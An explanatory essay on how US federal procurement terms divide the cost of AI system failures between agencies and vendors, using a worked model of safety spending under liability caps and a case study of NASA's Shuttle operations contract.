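# How Government Contract Terms Shape AI Vendors' Spending on Safety

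## How government contracts decide who pays when an AI system fails

A government contract for an artificial intelligence system sets a price and divides the cost of failure between the government and the vendor. That division affects the vendor's incentive to spend on safety, which here means testing the system, monitoring it in use, building safeguards and fixing faults. In the United States, most of the terms come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook and source of standard clauses for federal contracts. Federal agencies spent over $750 billion through federal contracts in fiscal year 2024, about 60% of it through the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026).

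Suppose an agency buys an AI system to screen applications for a benefit, and the system wrongly rejects several thousand people before anyone notices. Someone has to repair the software, the agency has to pay staff to decide the applications again, and the rejected applicants, some of whom went months without money they were due, may sue. A contract can require the vendor to pay the full cost of the repair but none of the other costs.

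### Contract types

Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor receives an agreed sum regardless of its costs. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an agency that agrees to pay $100 million for new cybersecurity software. The vendor makes a $10 million profit if the work costs it $90 million, but must cover any costs above $100 million itself.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the vendor's allowable costs (broadly, reasonable costs that belong to the contract) and, in most versions, adds a fee. In the Service's example of a missile detection system, the parties estimate the cost at $10 million and fix the fee at $2 million. The vendor receives the $2 million whether the work costs more or less than estimated, and the government pays any overrun.

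Incentive contracts fall between the two. For example, a contract for a space launch system might set a target cost of $200 million, a target fee of $16 million and an even split of any difference from the target cost. If the work costs $190 million, the vendor's fee rises to $21 million, and if it costs $210 million, the fee drops to $11 million. Where nobody can write a sensible formula in advance, the agency may use an award fee, a part of the fee that it grants or withholds based on its own judgment of the work. In one of the Service's examples, a drone vendor is guaranteed $1 million and can earn up to $10 million more, with a rating of "very good" earning it 80% of that $10 million.

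Suppose the vendor of the screening software is considering an extra $1 million of testing. It pays the full amount under a fixed price, half under the even split (through a smaller fee), and nothing under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, provided the agency accepts the cost as allowable. Repair costs during the contract are divided the same way, but they have the opposite effect on safety, because a vendor that must fix faults at its own expense has a reason to find them early.

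Other transaction agreements (OTs) are negotiated agreements, used mostly for research and prototypes, that are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The term refers to the legal basis of the agreement. The parties decide how the vendor is paid, along with nearly all the other terms.

### How agencies buy AI

Most federal AI purchases go through FAR Part 12, the rules for products and services already on sale in the commercial market. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the vendor's standard terms are the starting point, and that the regulation limits the agency's power to impose requirements that other customers do not. An agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and will often want more money. Part 12 also largely determines the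 contract type, because it prohibits cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial goods and services.

Many agencies add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to an enterprise software licence they already hold instead of buying AI separately. The terms of that licence then cover the AI too. Changing them for the AI alone would mean renegotiating the whole licence, so the default commercial terms usually stay in place.

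A third route runs through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA negotiates a master agreement with a vendor and puts the product on its schedule, a kind of catalogue from which other agencies order. Those agencies inherit the terms GSA accepted and have little authority to change them, so a single liability term can apply to orders across many agencies. The schedule is one type of umbrella contract, under which agencies place orders as needs arise. In fiscal year 2024, umbrella contracts of all types accounted for about 57% of Defense contract dollars and 63% of other agencies' contract dollars.

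FAR Part 15, the rules for negotiated contracts, gives an agency the most room within the FAR to write its own terms on data, transparency and use. Tillipman reports that agencies often avoid it for AI because it is slow. Other transactions (OTs) offer still more freedom. The Defense Department used them in 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

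More broadly, Tillipman complains that the quick commercial routes leave the government unable to secure the audit rights, data protections and transparency it needs for technology this consequential. That seems right about the government's bargaining power, but agencies might not get better terms for the same money elsewhere. A vendor that takes on unusual liability will charge for it or decline to bid, and negotiation takes months, during which the products can change.

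### Who pays by default

The table gives the starting positions. The commercial column comes from clause 52.212-4 in *Part 52*, the collection of standard clauses, as rewritten in August 2025 during an overhaul of the FAR. The other columns are more approximate because they depend more on which clauses the contracting officer, who signs for the government, puts in the contract.

| | Commercial fixed-price | Negotiated fixed-price | Cost-reimbursement | OT |
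|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defect repair** | Vendor repairs or replaces at no extra charge, or the government seeks a price cut | Vendor, out of the agreed price | Government as a rule, since repair is one more allowable cost | As negotiated |
| **Damage to government property** | Government, for defects in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides otherwise | Government, for defects in accepted items, if the contract includes a limitation-of-liability clause; vendor if its managers acted in bad faith | Same as negotiated fixed-price | As negotiated |
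| **Consequential damages** | Government, unless an express warranty provides otherwise | No general exclusion; contract law and negotiated terms decide | No general exclusion; contract law and negotiated terms decide | As negotiated |
| **Third-party claims** | Vendor covers patent, trademark and copyright claims; the clause does not assign the rest | No general rule; depends on the clauses chosen and on ordinary law | Vendor's insurance first, then possible government reimbursement | As negotiated |

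If the agency bought the screening system commercially, it can require the vendor to repair or replace a product that does not conform to the contract, or to perform a service again, at no increase in price. If that will not cure the defect, the agency can seek a price reduction. However, an agency that never specified a tolerable error rate may struggle to show that several thousand wrong rejections break the contract. It would then have to rely on the vendor's implied promise that the product is merchantable and fit for the particular purpose that the contract describes.

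The agency must also act within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered the defect, and before the item's condition changes substantially, unless the defect caused the change. It is unclear how these limits, which make sense for equipment such as a forklift, apply to a model that the vendor updates every few weeks. A vendor could argue that the version that rejected the applicants no longer exists.

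The agency's own losses are harder to assign. Losses that follow from a defect, as opposed to the cost of repairing or replacing the product, are called consequential damages. Under paragraph (p) of the commercial clause, the vendor "will not be liable to the Government for consequential damages" from defects in accepted items, except where an express warranty provides otherwise. That exclusion would probably cover the staff time spent on reopening thousands of files. The agency could argue otherwise if it bought a service rather than a licence. If the vendor's job was to deliver screening decisions, deciding the cases again looks like redoing a faulty service, which the vendor must do for free. Two agencies with the same software and the same failure could therefore face quite different costs, depending on how each described its purchase.

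The exclusion covers only accepted items, so most of the risk passes to the government at acceptance. Before accepting an item, the agency may inspect and test it, and may reject it if it fails. For manufactured goods, the FAR has a stronger tool called first article testing, which requires a sample to pass before production is approved. If the contract has the vendor run the tests, the vendor pays for them and for any repeats, and a failed sample counts as a failure to deliver. The government may waive the testing if it has already accepted an identical or similar item from the vendor. The clause is written for lots and units, which fits software badly, but a contracting officer could negotiate a similar requirement for software under Part 15.

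Damage to government property matters little for the screening system but a great deal for a drone or a vehicle. In a commercial purchase, the vendor bears the risk of loss of the goods until delivery. After that, if a defect damages other government property, the government absorbs that consequential loss. For other contracts, FAR subpart 46.8 covers vendor liability for government property. The overhaul kept this subpart, as the contents list in the law firm Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025) confirms. It also kept the three limitation-of-liability clauses that go with it: a general one, one for high-value items and one for services. These clauses relieve the vendor of liability for property damage caused by defects in what it supplied. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.246–24* (2023) makes an exception for willful misconduct or lack of good faith by the vendor's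 managerial personnel, meaning directors, officers and those who run all or most of the business or of a plant. An engineer's carelessness does not remove the protection. The protection applies only if the clause is in the contract, and a software purchase may well lack it.

The commercial clause requires the vendor to indemnify the government, that is, to cover its losses and legal costs, against claims of patent, trademark or copyright infringement, but not against claims by people the system harmed. If the applicants sue the agency, no standard clause makes the vendor cover the agency's losses. If they sue the vendor, the outcome depends on ordinary law and on the statutory and court-made protections that some vendors have. Vendors' own licences sometimes require the customer to indemnify the vendor. An agency cannot validly make an open-ended promise of that kind, because the Anti-Deficiency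 Act forbids federal commitments to pay money that Congress has not appropriated.

Cost-reimbursement contracts treat outsiders' claims more explicitly, through clause 52.228-7, which the overhaul also kept. A Defense Department rule, *228.311-1 Contract clause*, requires it in the department's cost-reimbursement contracts, except those for construction and architect-engineer work, unless the head of the contracting office waives it. Under the clause, as Mondaq's *When Federal Contracts Meet Insurance Coverage* describes it, the vendor must carry insurance, commonly workers' compensation, employer's liability, automobile and general liability, and third parties' claims go first to those insurers. The government may then repay the vendor for certain costs the insurance doesn't cover and for the reasonable cost of the required insurance. The four usual policies have little to do with a wrongly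 refused application, though the contracting officer can require others. A vendor with this clause stands to lose less from a lawsuit than one selling at a fixed price, so it has less financial reason to prevent one.

An OT has no default terms for any of the four rows or for settling disputes, so the parties negotiate them. Depending on who has more bargaining power, an agency could make an AI vendor liable for every wrongful rejection, or a vendor could get the government to waive everything.

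### Ending the contract

The government can terminate a contract however the parties have divided the damages, and it can do so in two ways. In a termination for convenience, the government ends a contract it no longer wants, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. Under the commercial clause, the vendor must stop work immediately. It receives a share of the price proportional to the work it has done, plus reasonable charges that resulted from the termination, but nothing for costs it could have avoided.

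An agency can terminate a contract for cause only if the vendor defaults, fails to comply with a term of the contract, or fails to give adequate assurances of future performance when the government asks for them. Unless the problem is late delivery, the agency must first send a cure notice, which gives the vendor a chance to fix it. If the agency then terminates, it owes nothing for goods or services it has not accepted, and the vendor is liable for the remedies provided by law. Under a negotiated fixed-price contract, those include the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere. A standard certificate in *Part 52* also requires bidders to disclose whether any federal agency has terminated one of their contracts for default in the past three years. For a company that depends on government work, having to disclose a termination may do more harm than losing the payment.

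Agencies still have reasons to hesitate before terminating for cause. If the termination was improper, it becomes a termination for convenience and the government pays accordingly. That risk is real with AI systems, because proving a breach takes a clear performance standard and evidence that the system fell below it. An agency that suspects its screening software is faulty but cannot prove it can safely terminate for convenience, pay the vendor for the work it did and look for another supplier. The vendor then loses little beyond future business.

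The standard penalties do not fill the gap. Clause 52.211-11 lets the contracting officer set liquidated damages, a sum agreed beforehand that replaces proof of actual loss, but only for delay, at a set amount per calendar day. A vendor that delivers a bad system on time pays nothing under the clause, but it might have to pay if it holds the system back a month for more tests. An agency that wants to charge the vendor for each wrongful decision has to write that term itself and persuade the vendor to sign.

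### Current policy on choosing a contract

On April 30, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), which makes fixed-price contracts with performance-based terms the default. The order argues that cost-reimbursement contracts give vendors little incentive to control costs, and it cites about $120 billion that agencies obligated on such contracts for consulting in fiscal year 2024. Contracting officers must now justify any other type of contract in writing. The head of the agency, or a non-career official acting for the head, must also approve those worth more than $100 million at the Defense Department, $35 million at NASA, $25 million at Homeland Security and $10 million elsewhere. The order also gave each agency 90 days to review its ten largest contracts that were not fixed-price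 and try to renegotiate them.

The detailed rules followed on June 25, when Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*, told agencies to adopt new text by July 15. The rules require the special justification only for contracts at or above the dollar thresholds, but contracting officers must still document their reasons for smaller ones. The rules cover existing contracts with at least 18 months left. They also cover fixed-price contracts that buy a set amount of effort rather than a result, so an agency cannot avoid them by paying a flat sum for a year of an AI team's time.

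Research and development, emergency purchases and the development of major systems before production are exempt. The research exemption is potentially large for AI, since a first-of-its-kind model for an agency's own use could well count as research. Under an older provision that remains in the regulation, a firm fixed price suits work whose risk is minimal or predictable, and officials should consider other contract types when there is no reasonable basis for setting such a price. It is doubtful that anyone can predict the cost of making a benefits-screening model safe, but a contracting officer who shares that doubt now needs stronger documentation to choose another contract type.

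A parallel policy favours commercial products. GovWin's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, has increased its scrutiny of agencies that choose customized contracts. The office's Memorandum M-26-12 implements Executive Order 14271, which directed agencies to greatly increase commercial buying.

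The two policies together steer AI purchases toward the first column of the table. The stated purpose of the April order is to hold vendors accountable, and it does so for cost overruns, because a vendor that underestimates the work pays the extra cost. But if the system fails in use, the commercial clause has the vendor repair it and leaves most of the remaining losses with the government, unless the agency negotiates a warranty that changes this.

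The clauses are still changing. Agencies have applied the overhauled FAR through class deviations, which are formal departures from the published regulation. The Department of Commerce (2025), for instance, postponed some of its effective dates from December 15, 2025 to January 15, 2026. Formal rules are to replace the deviations. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the law firm Wiley counts 20 parts of the regulation in the first set of proposals, on June 23, and 16 in the second, on September 18, with the last set expected before the end of 2026. The September set covers commercial purchasing and contract types, and Wiley notes that some proposals go further than the deviations did. Vendors may therefore hold contracts under the original FAR, the deviation text and eventually the final rules at the same time, according to the firm's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Anyone settling who pays for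 the rejected applications would first have to check which version the contract uses.

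## When a vendor gains from spending on safety: a worked model

The standard contract terms make an AI vendor pay for some consequences of a failure and leave the government and the people harmed to bear the rest. A small model shows how that split can change what the vendor spends on safety. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern in the results matters.

Take the agency with the benefits-screening system again, and suppose that a serious failure would cost $100 million in all, counting repairs, staff time and the applicants' losses. The vendor spends s million dollars on safety, and the probability of failure is

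p(s) = 0.2 · exp(−s/2)

With no safety spending, the system has a 20% chance of failing, and each additional $1.4 million or so halves it. The first million dollars lowers the risk to about 12%, which avoids almost $8 million of expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability). The sixth million avoids only about $650,000, so it costs more than it saves.

The total cost to everyone is the safety spending plus the expected harm, or s + 20·exp(−s/2). It is lowest when one more dollar of safety spending prevents one dollar of expected harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives 10·exp(−s/2) = 1, so s = 2·ln(10), or about $4.6 million. At that level, the risk is 2% and the total cost is about $6.6 million, compared with $20 million if the vendor spends nothing. Whether a 2% risk is acceptable depends on whether $100 million covers all the harm, which is debatable if some applicants lost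 their homes.

### A fixed price with a liability cap

Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor pays for safety out of its own profit. If it also had to pay the full $100 million after a failure, its total cost would be the same as society's, and it would choose to spend $4.6 million. But many contracts and some laws set a liability cap, which limits what a vendor has to pay regardless of the harm. With a cap of K million dollars, the vendor minimises s + 0.2K·exp(−s/2) by spending s = 2·ln(K/10) if K is above $10 million. At or below $10 million, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar of testing, the most productive one, saves it no more than a dollar.

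| Cap | Safety spending | Risk of failure | Vendor's expected cost | Expected cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 | 20% | $2.0 million | $18.0 million | $20.0 million |
| $20 million | $1.4 million | 10% | $3.4 million | $8.0 million | $11.4 million |
| $50 million | $3.2 million | 4% | $5.2 million | $2.0 million | $7.2 million |
| $100 million | $4.6 million | 2% | $6.6 million | $0 | $6.6 million |

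A vendor will charge more for accepting a higher cap. Raising the cap from $20 million to $50 million increases the vendor's expected cost by about $1.8 million and saves everyone else $6 million, so the government could cover the vendor's extra cost and still come out well ahead. Raising it from $50 million to $100 million costs the vendor another $1.4 million and saves others only $2 million. The difference is small enough to disappear if the vendor demands a premium for carrying a large, rare loss. An agency with limited bargaining power may therefore do better to press for a moderate cap than for unlimited liability.

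K can also stand for everything the vendor loses when the system fails, whether or not the contract mentions a cap. Under the standard commercial clause, K may be little more than the cost of the repair. If the repair costs $5 million, the model predicts no safety spending. Commercial AI vendors do test their products, so they must have other reasons to do so, such as their reputation with other customers.

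### When the government pays for the testing

If the government instead reimburses the safety spending and pays a fixed fee, the vendor has no reason to resist a test that the agency asks for or to propose one itself. Whether the vendor runs a test would probably depend on considerations outside the model, such as whether its engineers are busy with another customer.

Suppose next that the vendor loses a small part of its fee if the system fails, as it might under an award-fee contract. Every extra dollar of testing makes that loss less likely, and the government pays for the testing. Even with only $100,000 of fee at risk, the vendor wants to spend as much as the agency will approve. At $10 million of spending, the risk of failure would fall to about 0.1%, but the last $5.4 million would have avoided less than $2 million of expected harm. The agency therefore has to set the limit. To do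 that well, it needs to know how quickly testing reduces the risk, which the vendor usually knows better.

If the government reimburses half of the safety spending and the vendor's liability cap is $50 million, the vendor bears half of the total cost of safety spending and harm, so it chooses the efficient amount of safety spending, $4.6 million. A vendor chooses efficiently whenever it bears the same share of the safety spending as of the harm. With a $20 million cap, the government would have to reimburse 80% of the safety spending. An agency that cannot get a vendor to accept more liability could offer to pay for part of the testing instead, although the ban on cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products makes this harder for most AI purchases.

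### Vendors that cannot pay

Removing the liability cap from a contract does not help if the vendor has too little money to pay. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In his model, which has the same form as the one here, parties with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A startup worth $20 million that signs a contract with unlimited liability will therefore behave much like a large company with a $20 million cap. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, report that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. Such a promise from a small vendor adds little once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns.

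Evidence from pollution supports the direction of the effect. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. Production did not explain the rise, which apparently came from lower investment in pollution control. This response was much smaller than the one in the table, perhaps because regulators and neighbours also put pressure on polluters.

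Shavell also finds that the problem shrinks under a negligence rule, where a party that has taken proper care owes nothing. Suppose the screening contract frees the vendor from liability once it has spent $4.6 million on agreed tests. The vendor can comply, or spend less and risk having to pay. In the model, complying becomes cheaper once the vendor has about $37 million at stake, far below the $100 million it would take otherwise. But the agency has to define adequate testing in advance and then check that the vendor did it, since a spending figure alone would be easy to pad.

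Insurance could make up for a vendor's lack of assets, but the vendor may not want it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that the policyholder would never have borne. Governments can make insurance or a minimum level of assets compulsory, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out some firms with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful policyholders are, and to weaken it when they cannot. Tomei and colleagues hope that premiums will reward safer AI, but concede that the opacity of many systems makes their vulnerabilities hard to assess. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because insurers that cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones have to charge them the same.

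### Safety work that the contract does not describe

So far, we have treated safety spending as a single quantity with a single result. In practice, a vendor divides its effort among many tasks, and the agency can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

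The paper also offers an explanation for why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive. A homeowner can measure lateness but not attention to detail, and a builder with a bonus for speed would spend less time on the details. The paper proves that if the unmeasured work is essential and the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, the best contract (among those in which pay rises or falls in proportion to measured performance) has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

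An agency could create the same problem by penalising the screening vendor for its average error rate on a sample of applications. The vendor would tune the system for ordinary cases and might spend less time on applicants with irregular incomes or missing documents. The measured error rate could fall while the chance of a $100 million failure stayed the same or rose. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing work so that one party does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. For AI, that is an argument for paying a separate firm a flat fee to look for unusual faults.

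Vendors can also save money in ways that the contract does not forbid. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a private provider that can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality without breaching its contract. Suppose the screening vendor spends $500,000 finding a way to use fewer human reviewers. This saves it $1 million but adds $800,000 to the expected harm. The vendor gains $500,000, but society as a whole loses $300,000.

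The vendor also invests too little in improvements, because it has to develop them before bargaining with the government over payment. Under the model's assumption that the two sides split the gain equally, a safeguard worth $1 million that costs $600,000 to develop would bring the vendor only $500,000, so the vendor doesn't develop it. Government employees in the model make fewer harmful cuts but have weak incentives to improve anything, so doing the work in-house can turn out better or worse than contracting it out.

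Two studies of Swedish public services found different results for mortality under private provision. In Stockholm, chance largely determines whether a patient gets a public or a private ambulance. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on response time, which their contracts covered. But their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, which the contracts did not cover. The evidence suggests that the private firms saved money on staff quality. Bergman, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Privatization and quality*, found that mortality in elderly care fell after Sweden opened it to private providers, a change that also increased competition.

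Customer choice may explain the difference. Hart and colleagues argue that private providers have good incentives when customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. A family may be able to do that with a nursing home, but a patient waiting for an ambulance cannot. People applying for benefits are more like the ambulance patient, since they cannot choose another screening system and may not know that the agency uses one.

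The agency may also learn only after signing what the system needs. Under a fixed price, the vendor will want more money for any test or safeguard the contract left out, and the two sides must renegotiate. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) weighs the cost of renegotiating against the fixed price's stronger incentive to control costs, and concludes that cost-plus contracts become the better choice as projects grow more complex. Changes can be expensive even in familiar work such as highway paving, where *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis) estimates that the costs of adapting contracts average about 10% of the winning bid.

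In the worked example, a vendor with a $20 million cap stops spending on safety once the risk falls to 10%. If the agency then asks for another $1.4 million of testing, that testing lowers the risk to 5% and the expected harm by $5 million. The change is worth making unless negotiation and delay cost as much as the remaining $3.6 million, which is possible if the faulty system stays in use during the talks. This is a reason to doubt that the fixed-price default in the April 2026 executive order suits custom AI systems, though it may suit a finished product that an agency uses as sold.

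### Reputation and the reward for silence

A vendor that hopes for more government work has more to lose than the contract specifies. If a failure would cost it $30 million in future profits on top of a $20 million liability cap, it has $50 million at stake and spends $3.2 million on safety instead of $1.4 million. For a large AI company, the effect of a public failure on its other customers could matter more than any term in a federal contract.

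Reputation gives a vendor a reason to spend on safety only if buyers act on it. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, found that negotiated contracts for private building projects in Northern California tended to go to larger, more experienced builders. Public buyers in the same region used competitive bidding for 97% of their building projects, which leaves less room to favour a builder with a good record. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) warn that intense competition for customised work can let underqualified firms win. By contrast, an agency that has built its procedures around one vendor's software may be unable to leave that vendor even after a bad failure.

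Liability and reputational damage also depend on someone discovering the failure. A wrongful rejection may look just like a correct one to the applicant. If a vendor with $50 million at stake expects only one in five serious failures to be discovered, its expected loss from a failure is $10 million, and in the model it again spends nothing on safety.

The vendor will often learn of a serious fault before the agency does. Suppose it finds one in the screening system, and the contract imposes a $20 million penalty whether the vendor reports the fault or the agency discovers it. Reporting costs the vendor $20 million for certain. If the agency has a 30% chance of finding the fault on its own, staying silent costs an expected $6 million. Doubling the penalty makes silence more attractive, because the expected savings from staying silent rise from $14 million to $28 million.

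The agency could cut the penalty for reported faults to just under $6 million. The vendor already expected to lose only $6 million, so the cut would hardly change its reason to prevent faults, and the agency would learn of them in time to protect applicants. But a $6 million penalty is too small to induce any safety spending in the model. To get both disclosure and prevention, the agency could keep the $20 million penalty for reported faults and charge more than about $67 million for concealed ones. A liability cap could rule out such a large penalty, and a small vendor could not pay it. The agency can avoid this difficulty by getting better at detecting faults, for example through access to the system's logs or an easy way for applicants to challenge decisions.

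Even a well-designed penalty for concealing faults does not cover faults that the vendor never found. Monitoring costs money and reveals faults that the vendor must then report and pay for, so the vendor may spend least if it stops monitoring. The agency can counter this by specifying the monitoring in the contract, paying for it separately and checking the results itself.

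## Cost-reimbursement and fixed price compared: NASA's Shuttle and Starliner contracts

The Space Shuttle and Boeing's Starliner capsule are worth studying because one agency, NASA, bought crewed spaceflight first under a cost-reimbursement contract and then under fixed-price contracts, and investigators examined a serious failure under each type of contract. Neither vehicle is an AI system, but there is much less evidence from AI purchases.

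The comparison is rough. The Shuttle contract paid a company to run vehicles that NASA owned and had flown since the early 1980s, while the Starliner contract paid Boeing to develop a new spacecraft, so the difference in results is not due only to how NASA paid. A spacecraft failure is also much easier to notice than a wrongly rejected benefit application, and a benefits agency probably employs few engineers who could find the cause.

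### Running the Shuttle for costs plus a fee

In the mid-1990s, NASA was managing 86 separate Shuttle contracts with 56 firms on a shrinking budget. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, recounts that an advisory committee told NASA the Shuttle was now a mature system that needed considerably less oversight. The committee recommended putting operations under a single company. NASA's own safety panel replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA went ahead and chose United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Boeing soon bought Rockwell's half. NASA and United Space Alliance signed the Space Flight Operations Contract in October 1996, and its estimated value was $12.8 billion with an extension to 2004.

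NASA reimbursed the company's costs and added several kinds of fee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), an appendix by one of the inquiry's working groups, describes the fees in detail, though the Board did not necessarily share the group's conclusions. The fees could reach about $900 million, or roughly 10% of the contract's target value, and more than half of that amount was an award fee. Every six months NASA scored the company out of 100 and paid it that percentage of the available award fee, or nothing if the score was below 61.

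The table shows how much each area counted towards the score. Judging by what NASA paid in 2000 and 2001, about $27 million was available in each six-month period. The last column uses that figure to estimate what the company lost if its score in one area dropped by 10 points.

| Area | Weight | Fee lost for a 10-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Management effectiveness, including cost control | 25% | $675,000 |
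| Operational safety | 20% | $540,000 |
| Quality | 20% | $540,000 |
| Use of small businesses | 15% | $405,000 |
| Schedule | 5% | $135,000 |
| Keeping to the list of planned flights | 5% | $135,000 |
| Supportability | 5% | $135,000 |
| Cost of certain work | 5% | $135,000 |

Safety and quality together made up 40% of the score, but other fees weakened this incentive. The company kept 35 cents of every dollar by which it came in under the target cost, so it could make up for a 10-point drop in its safety score by cutting costs by about $1.5 million. Even more money depended on launch dates. When Discovery missed its planned launch by more than a week in the winter of 1999–2000, the company lost $2.9 million, as much as it would have lost if its safety score had fallen by more than 50 points.

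NASA had foreseen the danger and partly guarded against it by requiring the company to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fees, which rewarded results such as on-time launches and successful landings. But the award fee required only a total score of 61. Under the formula, a company that scored zero for safety and 90 in every other area would have averaged 72 and collected 72% of the money. NASA officials would surely have stepped in first, although the formula did not require it.

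Averaging hid poor work. NASA had combined the work of a dozen earlier contracts into one, and it weighted each supervising official's score by that official's share of the budget. In the six months to September 2000, the official in charge of vehicle engineering gave the company 60 because its managers had overseen an overhaul of Columbia poorly and its inspectors had missed corrosion. Under a separate contract, the company would have earned no award fee for that score. But vehicle engineering counted for only 22% of the total, so the combined score was 79 and the company received over $21 million. Over the first twelve periods, individual officials gave 24 scores below 80, but the final score never fell below that level.

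The working group suggested giving each official a separate share of the fee to award, so that a bad score in one area would visibly reduce the company's fee. In a later audit, NASA's Office of Inspector General (NASA OIG) found the same problem across the agency, where overly complex formulas had made award fees less effective.

An episode in 1999 shows how the fees could work against safety. That July, a short circuit five seconds after Columbia's launch cut power to two of its engine-control computers, and engineers traced it to a damaged wire. United Space Alliance then decided to inspect the wiring of the other Shuttles more thoroughly, which delayed their flights. Each delay cost the company about $3 million, FlightGlobal reported, and the company also paid for repairs to two of the vehicles. Mike McCulley, then its deputy programme manager, said the company knew what the delays would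 cost when it made the decision.

NASA had a reasonable case for a penalty, since it attributed the damage to poor workmanship. But the company lost the money because the flights were late. If the company had inspected less and launched on time, it would have kept its fee. The standard liquidated-damages clause has the same weakness. To its credit, the company paid for the inspections, which were badly needed. The first full inspection of Columbia's wiring found 4,884 anomalies.

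### What Columbia cost the company

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

Much of its account concerns cuts to funding and staff. The Shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Between 1993 and 2002, its workforce, including contractors, shrank from about 30,100 to 17,500, and the number of NASA employees in it fell from 3,781 to 1,718. The operations contract had also moved inspections from NASA employees to United Space Alliance, while NASA relied more on audits and surveillance.

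José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, had warned President Clinton about this in 1995. NASA had long had its own engineers and the contractor's engineers do the same work, so that each team could catch the other's mistakes. Garcia thought this arrangement was expensive but the most important reason for the Shuttle's success. In 2000, an independent review team urged NASA to make its safety staff an independent check again, and NASA stopped the staff cuts that year. Supporters of the contract had forecast savings of $500 million to $1 billion a year, but by one estimate it saved a little over $1 billion in total over its first six years.

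It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the contract. The staff cuts began in 1991, years before NASA signed it, and the foam came from a tank that Lockheed Martin built under a different contract. The Board's working group called it "extremely difficult" to show that the contract's structure caused anything, though it thought that combining so much work under one set of incentives might have given the company conflicting priorities. That seems a fair reading. The fee formula did not directly cause the foam loss, but the arrangement as a whole left fewer NASA engineers in a position to question the company's work.

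After the Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA began writing catastrophic-loss clauses into its Shuttle contracts, which reduced the contractor's fee after a disaster. Under the clause for newer fuel tanks, Lockheed Martin would lose $5 million or $10 million of its fee, depending on the type of failure, if the tank directly caused a death, the loss of a Shuttle or a failed mission. NASA had bought the tank that flew with Columbia under an earlier contract that had no such clause. Lockheed Martin had asked for considerably higher fees to accept one, and NASA's negotiators decided that it was not worth the price.

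They may have been right. A White House advisory committee estimated that recovering from the Challenger disaster had cost the country $12 billion, including a replacement Shuttle. A $10 million penalty is less than a thousandth of that, so it could hardly have changed how much Lockheed Martin spent on the foam. The clause might still have been a useful signal to the company's managers, but NASA would have paid for it on every tank.

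United Space Alliance did lose money after the accident. According to USA Today's *NASA docks contractor $45.2 million for Columbia* (2004), NASA withheld $45.2 million even though it said the company had done nothing specific to cause the accident. NASA's reason was that the company was an integral part of the team that had reached wrong conclusions about Columbia's safety before and during the flight. McCulley, by then the company's chief executive, told staff in *Note to USA employees regarding performance fee decision* (2004) that the company had itself offered the previous summer to give up part of its fee, so that nobody would benefit from the tragedy. NASA's letter announcing the cut also praised the company's achievements.

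This was the largest safety-related fee cut under the contract up to then, but the company had volunteered for at least some of it. It is therefore weak evidence that an agency can impose such a cut on a vendor that objects, although the contract let NASA set the award fee and gave the company no right to dispute it.

The amount was more than the whole award fee for a typical six-month period, but if the loss of Columbia cost the country about as much as the loss of Challenger, the company bore only about 0.4% of the harm. While the company was below the target cost, every dollar it spent on safety reduced its savings bonus by 35 cents. Under the benefits-screening model, a vendor should bear equal shares of safety spending and harm, but here the shares were about 35% and 0.4%.

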